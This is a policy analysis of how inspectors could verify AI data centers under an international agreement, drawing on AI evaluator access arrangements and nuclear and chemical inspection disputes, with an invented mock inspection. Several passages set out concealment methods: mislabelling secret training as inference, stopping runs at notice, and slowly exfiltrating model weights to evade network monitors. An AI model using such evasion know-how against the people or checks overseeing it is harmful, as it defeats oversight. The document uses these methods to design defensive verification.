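Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's rule on employees' statements. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumor but would be a poor one for an arms-control inspection. It would have barred the inspectors in Field Test 34 from reporting the technician's careless remark unless the host confirmed it or they found other proof.

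In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say OpenAI's program falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

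Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can appeal disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report. This lets a body outside the company's management check whether a redaction hid something important. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so a rival government would want a body that neither side controls.

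Publication rights have improved quickly. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Timing is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but it would give a host time to remove evidence of a secret training run. Inspectors should therefore secure the evidence before they tell the host what they suspect.

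### How access for evaluators can go wrong

With support from Google, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, examined the security side of such visits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, and describes three levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internal workings, and the highest gives full access, including to the weights and training data.

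Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including theft of the model, theft of the knowledge needed to build a similar one, and deliberate changes to the model. Some of the other risks don't require a spy on the evaluation team. For example, a criminal might steal an honest evaluator's password, or a company might forget to close an account when the work ends. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues also warn that seemingly low-risk access can help an attacker reach something more valuable.

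The framework puts full hardware and network specifications at the highest access level, alongside the model weights. Data center inspectors would need some of those specifications but none of the weights. Granting them that whole level would give them far more than they need, so an inspection agreement should grant access item by item.

The paper considers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. It advises planners to assume that a breach will happen, give each visitor only the access the task requires, and set an end date for that access. Those principles would apply even better to a rival's inspection team than to a friendly evaluator.

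### How far the precedent holds

Commercial audits are a strong precedent for physical entry. Operators escort auditors through sensitive buildings every year, and a host that already admits them needs a specific reason to bar inspectors from a room. However, auditors pose a smaller threat than inspectors, because a company can choose a firm it trusts and sue an auditor who leaks its secrets, while treaty inspectors would probably have some immunity from prosecution.

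Audits also show that outsiders can sample records without reading customers' data. An auditor who checks whether a manager approved a badge does not need to know what the badge holder was working on. Scheduler logs reveal more than badge logs, so they would still need redaction.

The main difference is that an auditor tests whether a procedure works, while a treaty inspector needs to establish a fact, such as how many accelerators a site is running. At the imaginary site, everyone who entered the building could have had proper approval, and the auditors could have issued a flawless SOC 2 report, while the host ran 90,000 accelerators instead of 70,000. Even an audit of the equipment list would ordinarily look for carelessness, such as unrecorded servers, and would rely on the company to say where its equipment was.

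Another problem is who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies could shop around for favorable auditors. They recommend standard terms, disclosure of financial ties and research into other ways to pay auditors. The "friendly" auditor whom the chip smugglers allegedly arranged is an extreme example. In inspections between rival states, the inspected state must not be able to hire or replace the inspection team. The states could share the cost through an international body, much as banks split the cost of a pooled audit.

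Commercial audits are also weak against organized deception. Auditing standards require auditors to consider fraud, but auditors depend on the company for the system description, the logs and the staff they interview. A state could order the staff to tell the same story and have its intelligence services forge supporting records. In the four-level framework of Brundage and colleagues, the best current AI assessments reach only the lowest level, while ruling out significant deception by the company would require the highest. A clean commercial audit is therefore useful background for an inspection, but a rival state would be unwise to accept it as proof of a chip count or a workload.

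### What a mock inspection could borrow

The SOC 2 report format would need little change. The host would describe the site, mark its boundary and have a senior official sign the declaration. It would also list every room, tenant or supplier that the description leaves out, so that inspectors could ask about each one. The inspection report would set out each claim, the test, the result and any exception, with space for the host's reply. Like SOC 2 auditors, inspectors should not be allowed to rely on spoken answers alone.

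The organizers could borrow contract terms from DORA. A data center operator could require every tenant to permit agreed checks, which would prevent the dispute described earlier over the covered row of racks. A pooled team would also let several governments or research groups take part while the host escorted only one set of visitors.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies grant evaluators' requests for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluators the reason. In a mock inspection, the host could write the reason on a form, next to the substitute it offers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest physically separating evaluators from unrelated work and limiting what evaluators can take off site.

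The inspectors could write a complete report for a small group that both sides have approved and a redacted one for everyone else. In the redacted report, they could state how the redactions affected each conclusion. When the visit ends, both sides should check a list of every badge, account and instrument to confirm that the host has closed or recovered each one, except for the seals and monitors they have agreed to leave in place.

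An operator could hold the first rehearsal during an audit it has already scheduled. The auditors have already signed confidentiality agreements and know the building. After checking the badge log, they could pick 25 racks at random, count the trays in each and compare the serial numbers with the operator's list. This would take about four hours at ten minutes a rack, and would show whether the operator can produce an accurate list and open the chosen racks without revealing customer information.

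## How might a host hide a violation, and how should a rehearsal play that part?

A rehearsal held during a scheduled audit would test the operator's procedures but show almost nothing about whether inspectors can detect a violation, because an honest host has no violation for them to find. Inspectors could correctly report "no violation" without inspecting anything. The planners of Field Test 34 avoided this problem by mixing fake weapons with real ones.

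A mock inspection therefore needs a *concealment team*, a few members of the mock host team assigned to hide a planted violation, and *umpires*, neutral exercise staff who know what the site contains. The disputes in Syria, Iran and Iraq described below actually happened, while the classification of concealment, the concealment team's rules and the locked-room case are illustrative.

### What each kind of concealment contradicts

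| Kind of concealment | Claim it attacks | Evidence that may not fit | Innocent cause of the same mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or substituted accelerators | Count | Purchase records, peak power, cooling | Late deliveries, recent repairs |
| Disguised connections | Cluster layout | Spare switches, sampled cables, traffic between "separate" clusters | Backup links, a half-finished upgrade |
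| False records | Past use | Power readings, bills, employees' accounts | Clock errors, restarted jobs |
| Forbidden work made to look permitted | Type of work | Re-run samples, the rhythm of power use | New software, unusual demand |
| Safety, privacy or delay as a pretext | Any of them | How the host treats its own technicians and auditors | A real hazard or contract |

A host usually has to falsify several things at once. Suppose it keeps 50 undeclared racks in a room that is missing from the floor plan. At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 3,600 accelerators draw about 4.7 megawatts, and the cooling plant must remove as much heat. A supplier sold and delivered the machines, and technicians repair them. An extra 5 percent proves little on a site that draws 91 megawatts, but the host has much more to explain if the supplier's invoices and a technician's account also point to more machines. Inspectors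 should compare evidence that different people control, because two reports from the same host software can agree and both be false.

A pretext is harder to expose because the host doesn't have to forge anything and may need to keep inspectors out for only a few hours. Inspectors can check whether the host applies the same rule to everyone. If the host closes a hall to them because of a coolant leak while technicians work there without protective clothing, the leak is a poor reason for keeping inspectors out.

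### Syria's pumps

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building near Deir al-Zor in eastern Syria. Syria said the site had been military and had no nuclear role, and by the end of October workers had cleared and leveled the ground. In June 2008, Syria let IAEA inspectors into every building on the site but not into three other places that governments had linked to the site. Satellite images of those places showed landscaping and the removal of large containers soon after the agency asked to visit, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008).

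The inspectors could no longer examine the destroyed building, so they tested Syria's explanations instead. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes the contradictions they found. Syria said the site's pumps sent river water to a civilian treatment plant about 5 kilometers away, but it connected the pumps to that plant only after the bombing. Before then, pipes ran to the building and back toward the river. Syria also said it had bought barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

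Soil samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. The agency thought this improbable because of the particles' form and distribution. It repeatedly offered to arrange access that would protect Syria's military secrets, a form of managed access, but Syria did not accept. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

Confirmation took another 15 years. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the new authorities reported a hidden store and gave inspectors access. On September 1, 2026, the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction and that the store held about 73 metric tons of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). Excavation had also exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Inspectors found no nuclear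 material at two other locations and were still waiting for sample results (Zappei, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, 2026). The agency's board closed the case on September 9, according to Reuters (*IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

A host can also change its story to correct it. At a small Syrian research reactor, inspectors found uranium particles that did not match the declared inventory. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the samples supported neither explanation. It then admitted to unreported experiments. New samples were consistent with that account, and in 2011 the agency returned to handling the matter through routine inspection.

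When a host delays an inspection on safety grounds, inspectors may never be able to tell whether it used the time to hide a violation. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of an inspection at the Barzah research center near Damascus. Syria postponed it, citing security concerns, and inspectors entered more than five weeks after the first notice. Neither that inspection nor another in November found a violation. The student note *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* suggests that Syria could have used the time to move chlorine, but offers no direct evidence that it did. Syria was at war, so its security concerns may have been real.

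### Iran's workshop and cleaned sites

In March 2003, Iran refused inspectors access to the Kalaye Electric Company, a small complex near Tehran that had passed as a watch factory. Iran acknowledged making parts there for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but said it had tested them only in simulations, without nuclear material (IAEA (2003)). It also refused to allow environmental samples. The head of its atomic energy organization argued that the workshop was not a nuclear site and that allowing samples would invite many similar requests, according to Electricity Forum's *Iran reiterates no sampling at alleged nuke plant*.

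Iran allowed sampling in August, and the IAEA reported in November that the samples contained enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared inventory. Iran had admitted in October that it tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002 (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*). In this case the suspicion was correct, and five months of delay had not removed the evidence.

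Later disputes show how much hiding a violation depends on thorough cleaning. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) covers four undeclared locations. At Varamin, Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, yet inspectors still found uranium particles in 2020. Iran cleaned Lavisan-Shian so thoroughly that the agency saw no value in another visit. With nothing useful left to do, the agency told Iran in 2022 that the question of that site was "no longer outstanding", but maintained that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material there.

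In June 2025 the IAEA's board described Iran's cleaning of sites and inaccurate explanations as consistent with concealment (IAEA 2025). The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, replies that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirms that the program is peaceful. Murphy reported no progress by September 2026. Many data halls would resemble the Iranian site at Lavisan-Shian, because a deleted training run leaves no dust for inspectors to collect.

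### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Iraq deceived inspectors at first. In July 1991, after inspectors photographed undeclared nuclear equipment, Saddam Hussein ordered many undeclared weapons to be secretly destroyed. Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992 and said it had no documents to prove it.

In *Iraq Concealment* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008), UN inspectors describe trying to check Iraq's claim that it had taken about ten truckloads of missile equipment to a dry riverbed and blown them up. They found evidence of more than 100 vehicles, which had left days before any explosions began. Iraq had denied that any documents existed, but it handed over 150 boxes of them after the former head of its military industry defected in August 1995. The inspectors concluded that senior officials had run a concealment program for over four years without detection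 and might still be running it.

However, a 2006 CIA review, quoted by PJ Media (2012), found that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995 and that analysts had spent too little time considering that possibility. Each new disclosure made the analysts more suspicious, and their suspicion convinced Iraqi leaders that the inspections were political, according to passages in LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread*. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq's failure to document the destruction of its weapons had greatly complicated verification and prolonged sanctions. An AI host that scraps accelerators or deletes logs without witnesses could likewise be disbelieved even if its statements are true.

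Obstruction is useful evidence of cheating only if honest hosts seldom obstruct. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a host is cheating, and that 80 percent of cheating hosts would refuse a given request. A refusal raises the chance of cheating to 64 percent if 5 percent of honest hosts would also refuse, but to only 18 percent if 40 percent would. These numbers are invented, and in real disputes nobody knows how often honest hosts refuse. Repeated rehearsals could provide a rough estimate, because the umpires know which hosts were honest.

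### Rules for the concealment team

The team needs a budget so that outsiders can interpret the result. The organizers might allow six people, $250,000 and 20 racks. If the team hides those racks from eight inspectors for three days, readers know roughly how many people and how much money the deception took.

The concealment team also needs two time limits. The first, perhaps two weeks, covers preparation. The second runs from the notice of inspection to the inspectors' entry and should match the draft rules. If a real host would have 24 hours' notice, the team must not learn the date any earlier.

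To protect live services, the team should plant violations only on machines the operator has set aside, using invented customers and harmless training jobs. It may not touch fire alarms, emergency power or cooling controls. It may pretend a room is unsafe, but the umpires must know the hazard is false, and everyone needs a code phrase that means a real emergency. The umpires can stop the exercise at any time.

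Before the inspectors arrive, the team gives the umpires a sealed plan that states what it has hidden, which records it has changed and what it will say if asked. The umpires check that the violation exists and that it would break the draft agreement. They also keep copies of the original records so the operator can restore them. If the team changes its plan during the inspection, it tells the umpires immediately. Without the plan and these updates, a team could claim afterward that inspectors had found only a decoy.

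The rules should also cover spying. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, highlight the IAEA's finding that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. In most runs the concealment team should know only what the inspectors tell the host. In a few, the umpires could give the team the inspectors' plan to see how much harder detection becomes.

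### Honest runs among the dishonest ones

If every run contains a violation, inspectors will keep searching until they find something to accuse the host of. The umpires should therefore decide by a secret random draw whether each run is honest. They should draw separately for every run, because inspectors who knew that exactly four of eight runs were dishonest could stop looking once they had caught four.

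In a rehearsal, an honest host must still behave like a real one. It should have secrets to protect, cover some equipment, refuse some requests and make ordinary mistakes in its logs. If only dishonest hosts do these things, inspectors will learn to treat them as proof of guilt, as analysts did with Iraq. The exercise should count a false accusation as a failure. The inspectors in Field Test 34 wrongly rejected some real weapons, and a similar error at a data center could wreck an agreement.

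Ordinary staff should agree in advance to take part but should not know which kind of run they are in. Otherwise a nervous technician might give the answer away, and the inspectors would learn little about their own methods.

### The customer's locked room

Suppose inspectors at the imaginary site find a locked room with 20 racks. The host says it is a hospital's secure area and the contract forbids visitors. The umpires have prepared an honest version, in which the room holds the hospital's ordinary servers, and a dishonest one, in which it holds 1,440 undeclared accelerators.

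| Inspectors' request or host's response | Honest host | Dishonest host | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host refuses entry at first | Obeys its contract | Hides the racks | No |
| Host asks for six hours to reach the customer | Needs the time | Wants the time | No |
| Inspectors ask for the contract, with the name covered | Shows it | Shows a forgery | No |
| An agreed third party contacts the hospital independently | Hospital confirms | Needs a hospital that will lie | Often |
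| Inspectors meter every power supply to the room | About 200 kilowatts | About 2,000 if all the racks are running | Sometimes |
| Inspectors choose four racks for the host to uncover | Ordinary servers | Accelerators | Yes |

As with the bank's covered row, a low meter reading proves little, because the host may have switched racks off. Uncovering racks gives much better evidence, even if the host has mixed in some ordinary servers. If only five of the 20 racks held accelerators, uncovering four at random would reveal at least one of those five 72 percent of the time.

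Inspectors can safely grant the six hours if they first install the meter and then watch every exit from the room and every vehicle that leaves the building. Otherwise the host could empty the room before they enter.

The difficult case is an honest host whose customer refuses both the telephone call and the uncovering, because it looks exactly like a dishonest host that has invented the customer. The inspectors should report the room as unresolved, not as a violation, and list the substitutes the host offered. A refusal would be much more suspicious if the operator's contracts already permitted such checks.

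### Would published results teach cheaters?

A report that explained how the team fooled the inspectors would help other hosts do the same. But complete secrecy would let an operator or government hide an embarrassing failure, and outsiders would have no reason to trust a claimed success.

The organizers could publish the kind of concealment, the red team's budget and how often inspectors caught the concealment, while giving the exact method only to people who can fix the weakness. They could release more once a repeat exercise shows that the fix works. If no fix exists, they should still say publicly that the check cannot support the claim. Amodo reports that the red team attacking Lucid Computing's test racks publishes negative findings, so researchers already accept some of the risk of disclosure. Withholding details offers less protection against a major state, which can run its own secret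 rehearsals, than against a company or a small government.

### A small team playing a state

A concealment team from the host's own side will lack a real adversary's resources. Iraq's concealment effort involved a high-level committee and security convoys that passed checkpoints without papers. A state could also prepare for years, forge suppliers' records and punish employees who talk. Six people with two weeks cannot reproduce that, and they may go easy on colleagues.

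A win by the hiding team is still informative. If a small team can hide 20 racks, a state probably can too, and the procedure needs to change. If the inspectors catch the team, they have shown only that they can defeat a weak opponent. The organizers should therefore repeat the exercise, giving the team larger budgets, to look for the point where detection starts to fail. Umpires can also simulate some of a state's powers, for example by giving inspectors false supplier records that look genuine. An outside team with a cash prize for escaping detection would have less reason to hold back.

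A mock inspection cannot test whether a large conspiracy would stay secret. A real state can use more people for concealment than a mock team can, but any of them may eventually talk. A defector exposed much of Iraq's deception, and a new government revealed Syria's hidden uranium.

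## How would a mock inspection of an AI data center run, and what would it test?

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no public report of a mock inspection of an AI data center, though a government or company may have held one in private. Related events include a set of table-top exercises and a workshop, neither of which sent inspectors into a data hall. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access.

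The exercise described here is therefore a worked example with invented events and results. It uses the same imaginary site as before, rounded up to 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators each.

### Mandate, agreement and teams

An operator volunteers the site, and two research groups supply the teams. The inspectors' mandate contains three questions, and they may not pursue any others:

- Does the site hold 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators, plus a laboratory with four racks of test equipment?
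- Do the 1,000 racks form ten separate clusters, one in each data hall?
- Has the site done only inference, using permitted models, for the past 90 days?

The third question concerns inference-only verification. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against devoting most of the field's effort to it, but it suits a first exercise because even a small training job breaks an inference-only rule.

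The host could model its declaration on the one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which adapts the itemized list that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. It would cover chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, and it would stay confidential. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body can demand such a list, but a mock inspection wouldn't face that obstacle if the operator volunteered.

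The facility agreement sets the inspectors' routes, lets them open up to 150 racks, specifies the power meters and lists a substitute for everything the host may cover. It also defines words such as "site" and "rack", because a disagreement over what "the facility" meant took up much of the inspectors' time in the 2010 British-Norwegian exercise. Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, call such definitions "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026).

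The mock inspection has eight inspectors, a host team of twelve, a concealment team of six and four umpires. The host team needs training as much as the inspectors do. The CTBTO's *realistic Inspected State Party as a required OSI integrated exercise participant* (2025) treats the inspected state as a key role and explains how the organization trained and equipped the people who played it in a 2024 exercise.

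The teams could first try the rules in a tabletop exercise. Yanikömer's *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament* describes one that took a day and a half and simulated the disarmament of three fictional nuclear states. A similar session would expose gaps in the facility agreement before the operator had to interrupt any work.

Three weeks before the visit, the organizers install a power meter on each data hall, and the host starts sending the inspectors a nightly fingerprint of its job log. The umpires then draw lots in secret to decide whether the run will be honest.

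### Three days on site

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | Inspectors give 24 hours' notice; the host stops deleting records |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | Inspectors arrive, and both sides check the instruments |
| 09:00 | The host gives its briefing and points out sensitive areas |
| 10:00 | Inspectors present their plan |
| 11:00–19:00 | Three pairs count racks; the fourth negotiates over the laboratory |
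| Wednesday | Three pairs trace cables; the fourth reads the redacted job log |
| Thursday morning | Inspectors compare the log with the power record and choose jobs to re-run |
| Thursday afternoon | Both sides write the joint report |
| Friday | Umpires reveal what the site contained |

The three pairs open 138 randomly chosen racks, enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false rack if there are 20. At ten minutes a rack, this takes them about seven and three-quarter hours. On Wednesday they check every cable that leaves a cluster and 300 random cables inside the clusters. At five minutes each, the random cables take just over eight hours.

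### Negotiating over the laboratory

The host does not want anyone to enter the laboratory because it contains prototypes of an accelerator that the company has not announced. The negotiation goes as follows:

1. The host refuses entry and offers a signed statement that the room holds four racks.
2. The inspectors reply that the facility agreement does not let them rely on a statement alone. They need to know how much computing capacity is in the room and whether it is connected to the clusters. If the host can show both, they will not ask to see a prototype.
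3. The host lets them put an agreed meter on every power supply to the room, and one inspector watches the door. The meter shows 380 kilowatts.
4. Some racks might be switched off, so the inspectors ask to look in from the doorway. The host covers the equipment first. The inspectors count six covered racks, not four. The host says two are empty frames and uncovers them, and they are empty.
5. Twelve optical fibers leave the room. The host hides their labels behind numbered tags, and the inspectors follow each fiber. Nine go to storage servers, but the other three go to two of the supposedly separate clusters. The host says they are left over from a test. Staff unplug them, and the inspectors seal the ports.

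The power reading gives a rough limit on the room's capacity. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 380 kilowatts would run about 290 H100s. If the prototypes do 2.6 times as much work with the same power, as the earlier estimate suggests for chips two years newer, the room holds the equivalent of about 760 H100s. That is about 1 percent of the site's capacity if its other accelerators are H100s, and the inspectors accept it. The limit would be much less reassuring if the prototypes were ten times as efficient as H100s.

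The talks take four and a half hours. The inspectors never see the prototypes, but they learn how much power four racks of them draw, which a competitor would like to know. If the two sides had not agreed by the end of the day, the inspectors would have reported the room as unresolved.

### The joint report

| Claim | Finding | Main evidence | Host's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Consistent | 138 racks matched the list; power limit for the laboratory | Accepts |
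| Connections | Discrepancy, now corrected | Three undeclared fibers; all 300 sampled cables matched | Left over from a test |
| Inference only, last three weeks | Contradicted | One hall's power use showed the rhythm of training on nine nights; one re-run did not match its recorded output | Wrong label in the log |
| Inference only, earlier weeks | Unresolved | No record from outside the host's control | None |

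On Friday the umpires open the concealment team's sealed plan. The team had trained a harmless model at night on 20 racks, logged the work as inference for an invented customer, and stopped it one minute after the inspectors gave notice. The 20 racks made up a fifth of the hall's load, the smallest share covered in the simulations described earlier.

The three fibers really were left over from a test. If the inspectors had called them a violation, the umpires would have recorded a false accusation, even though the host was cheating elsewhere.

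### Routine visits and challenge inspections

The hypothetical exercise is a routine visit, so the inspectors have a declaration, a facility agreement and three weeks of meter readings. In a challenge inspection, they might have none of these. *Article X* of a draft treaty, published on the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, contains detailed rules for challenge inspections of suspected AI sites.

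| | Routine visit in the exercise | Challenge inspection under *Article X* |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Scheduled or randomly timed check | Credible information about dangerous AI activities |
| Approval | Already in the facility agreement | Majority of the Executive Council |
| Time before access | 24 hours | At most 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection |
| Inspectors | Standing team | Agency officials approved by the inspected country and the country that asked |
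| Annual limit | Set by the facility agreement | 20 in each country, unless the Council changes it |
| Earlier evidence | Counts, seals, meters, log fingerprints | Possibly only a tip or satellite pictures |

The 24-hour limit is much tighter than the chemical treaty's 108 hours. Officials may also search people leaving the site, which the chemical treaty forbids, so an employee could not simply walk out with a drive. But inspections are harder to approve under *Article X*, which requires a majority to vote for them. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

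A suspected country could also delay the inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors. To prevent this, the draft would have the agency keep lists of inspectors whom countries have already approved, but it has no provision for a country that approves nobody. *Article X* also requires inspectors to protect sensitive information, but it includes neither a list of things the host may cover nor a duty for the host to offer a substitute. A mock challenge inspection would need to add both.

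The agency's own analysis can lead to an inspection, so no government has to make the first accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, would go further and let unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Their essay came out of an April 2026 research event at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament center at Uppsala University. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger avoids that problem, but frequent false alarms would send inspectors to many honest sites and soon use up an annual limit of 20 inspections.

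*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, another team at the event, found that international bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge procedures in the centre's treaty data. In agreements between two states, the states ran 58 of the 61 verification procedures. A US-Chinese agreement with a neutral inspectorate would therefore be unusual. The figures count what treaties provide for, so they do not show which kind of inspector catches more cheating.

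### When the evidence can vanish in seconds

A shorter deadline makes it harder to hide hardware. A host that had to remove 2,500 undeclared servers within 24 hours would need to move about 104 an hour past the people watching the exits. A shorter deadline has little effect on a host that wants to hide a training run, because staff can stop the run with one command and quickly copy the model off site. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which a single 400-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in 40 seconds.

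Even an hour's notice would therefore be too long. Inspectors need evidence that already exists when they give notice and that the host can no longer change.

**Preserved records.** The nightly fingerprints do part of this job. Some researchers want AI companies to keep suitable records anyway. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log all its work in GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

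If a 6 percent error let 6 percent of the imaginary site's annual capacity go to hidden work, that work could total about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is about half the 10²⁶ threshold in national rules but about 50 times the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

**Early monitoring of exits and networks.** Guards at the gate can stop a host from removing servers or drives, but not from deleting files or sending data out over a network. *Article X* provides for inspecting people and vehicles but doesn't mention networks. Inspectors could add a device that measures how much data leaves the building without reading it.

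Starting the device at the moment of notice might still be too late. Suppose the site serves only text, and its outgoing answers need about as much capacity as the incoming text in the earlier estimate, or about 380 megabits a second. If the host sent out the 2-terabyte model in a few minutes, the burst would be obvious, but spreading the copy over the previous 30 days would raise outgoing traffic by only about 1.6 percent, which might look like a few more users.

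**Standing instruments.** A meter that is always on can record a run before anyone suspects it. In the tests described earlier, Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training within seconds. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97 percent of declared idle time. Inspectors would notice that mistake at once, but they might get no warning if the host had corrupted a recording.

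A first exercise should probably rely on simple power meters. Network taps could provide more detail, but Cankaya's design depends on inspectors confirming that every device is correctly wired and installed, and Cankaya wants critics to look for flaws in it on paper before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory.

| Evidence | If the host stops the job and deletes its files at notice | If the host mislabels the job from the start |
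|---|---|---|
| Visit only | Little remains | The log and the machines may agree |
| Nightly log fingerprints | A deleted or altered entry is detectable | The false entry looks valid |
| Exit and network monitoring | Can catch removal, but not deletion | May catch the finished model leaving |
| Standing power meter | The readings remain | The readings may contradict the label |

The organizers could measure how much each remedy helps by repeating the invented run with different inspection teams. One team would get no earlier evidence, another would get the log fingerprints, and a third would get both the fingerprints and the meter history. The concealment team would stop its job at the same moment each time.

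A preserved record may still come too late to be useful. Daley points out that an agreement provides no warning if a run is detected only after the host has trained and copied the model. Someone must therefore read the meters continuously and have the authority to demand quick access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise want to rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop. For checking claims about workload, this is better than expecting inspectors to catch a violation as it happens.

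### Keeping score

| Score | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Violations found | Share of dishonest runs in which the inspectors identify the planted violation and give evidence |
| False alarms | Share of honest runs in which they report a violation |
| Secrets leaked | Share of items on a sealed list that separate analysts can work out from the inspectors' notes |
| Disruption | Accelerator-hours and staff hours lost |
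| Time | Hours from notice to a finding on each claim |

The organizers should report these scores separately. Inspectors who found every violation by reading the host's model weights would score perfectly on the first line, but no government would accept their method. The organizers should also count unresolved findings, because a team could otherwise avoid false alarms by never reaching a conclusion.

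Even a fairly accurate procedure can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, and 5 percent of them are breaking the rules. The procedure detects 80 percent of violations and raises a false alarm at 10 percent of honest sites.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating sites | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest sites | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

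Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are correct. A government that treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse 95 hosts.

A second check can help. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 32 violating sites and about 10 honest ones will fail both checks, so about 77 percent of the sites that fail both will be violators. However, 8 of the 40 violators caught by the first check will pass the second. The improvement will be smaller if the same thing causes both mistakes, such as an unusual program that makes two power monitors give the same wrong result.

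### What ten successes out of ten prove

Suppose inspectors find the violation in all ten dishonest runs. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence, set the chance of ten straight successes to 5 percent:

(1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.26.

The procedure might therefore miss up to about 26 percent of similar violations. Likewise, after ten honest runs without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of sites were violating the rules, only about 17 percent of alarms would be correct, even if inspectors caught every violation.

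The upper limit on the miss rate falls to 10 percent after 29 straight successes and to 5 percent after 59. If half the runs are honest, completing 59 dishonest runs takes about 118 exercises, or nearly a year on site at three days each. Operators are unlikely to agree to that. Organizers can more easily repeat the separate checks, for example by giving many analysts the same redacted log with different false entries. They would then use full exercises to find problems between people, such as the dispute over the laboratory.

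The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and the violations are similar, but a team that has seen the same trick nine times will probably spot it the tenth time. Daley recommends that testers agree on the threat in advance, disclose their funding, have others repeat the test and publish confidence intervals. These steps would make it harder for supporters or opponents of an agreement to exaggerate one result.

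### Inspectors and money

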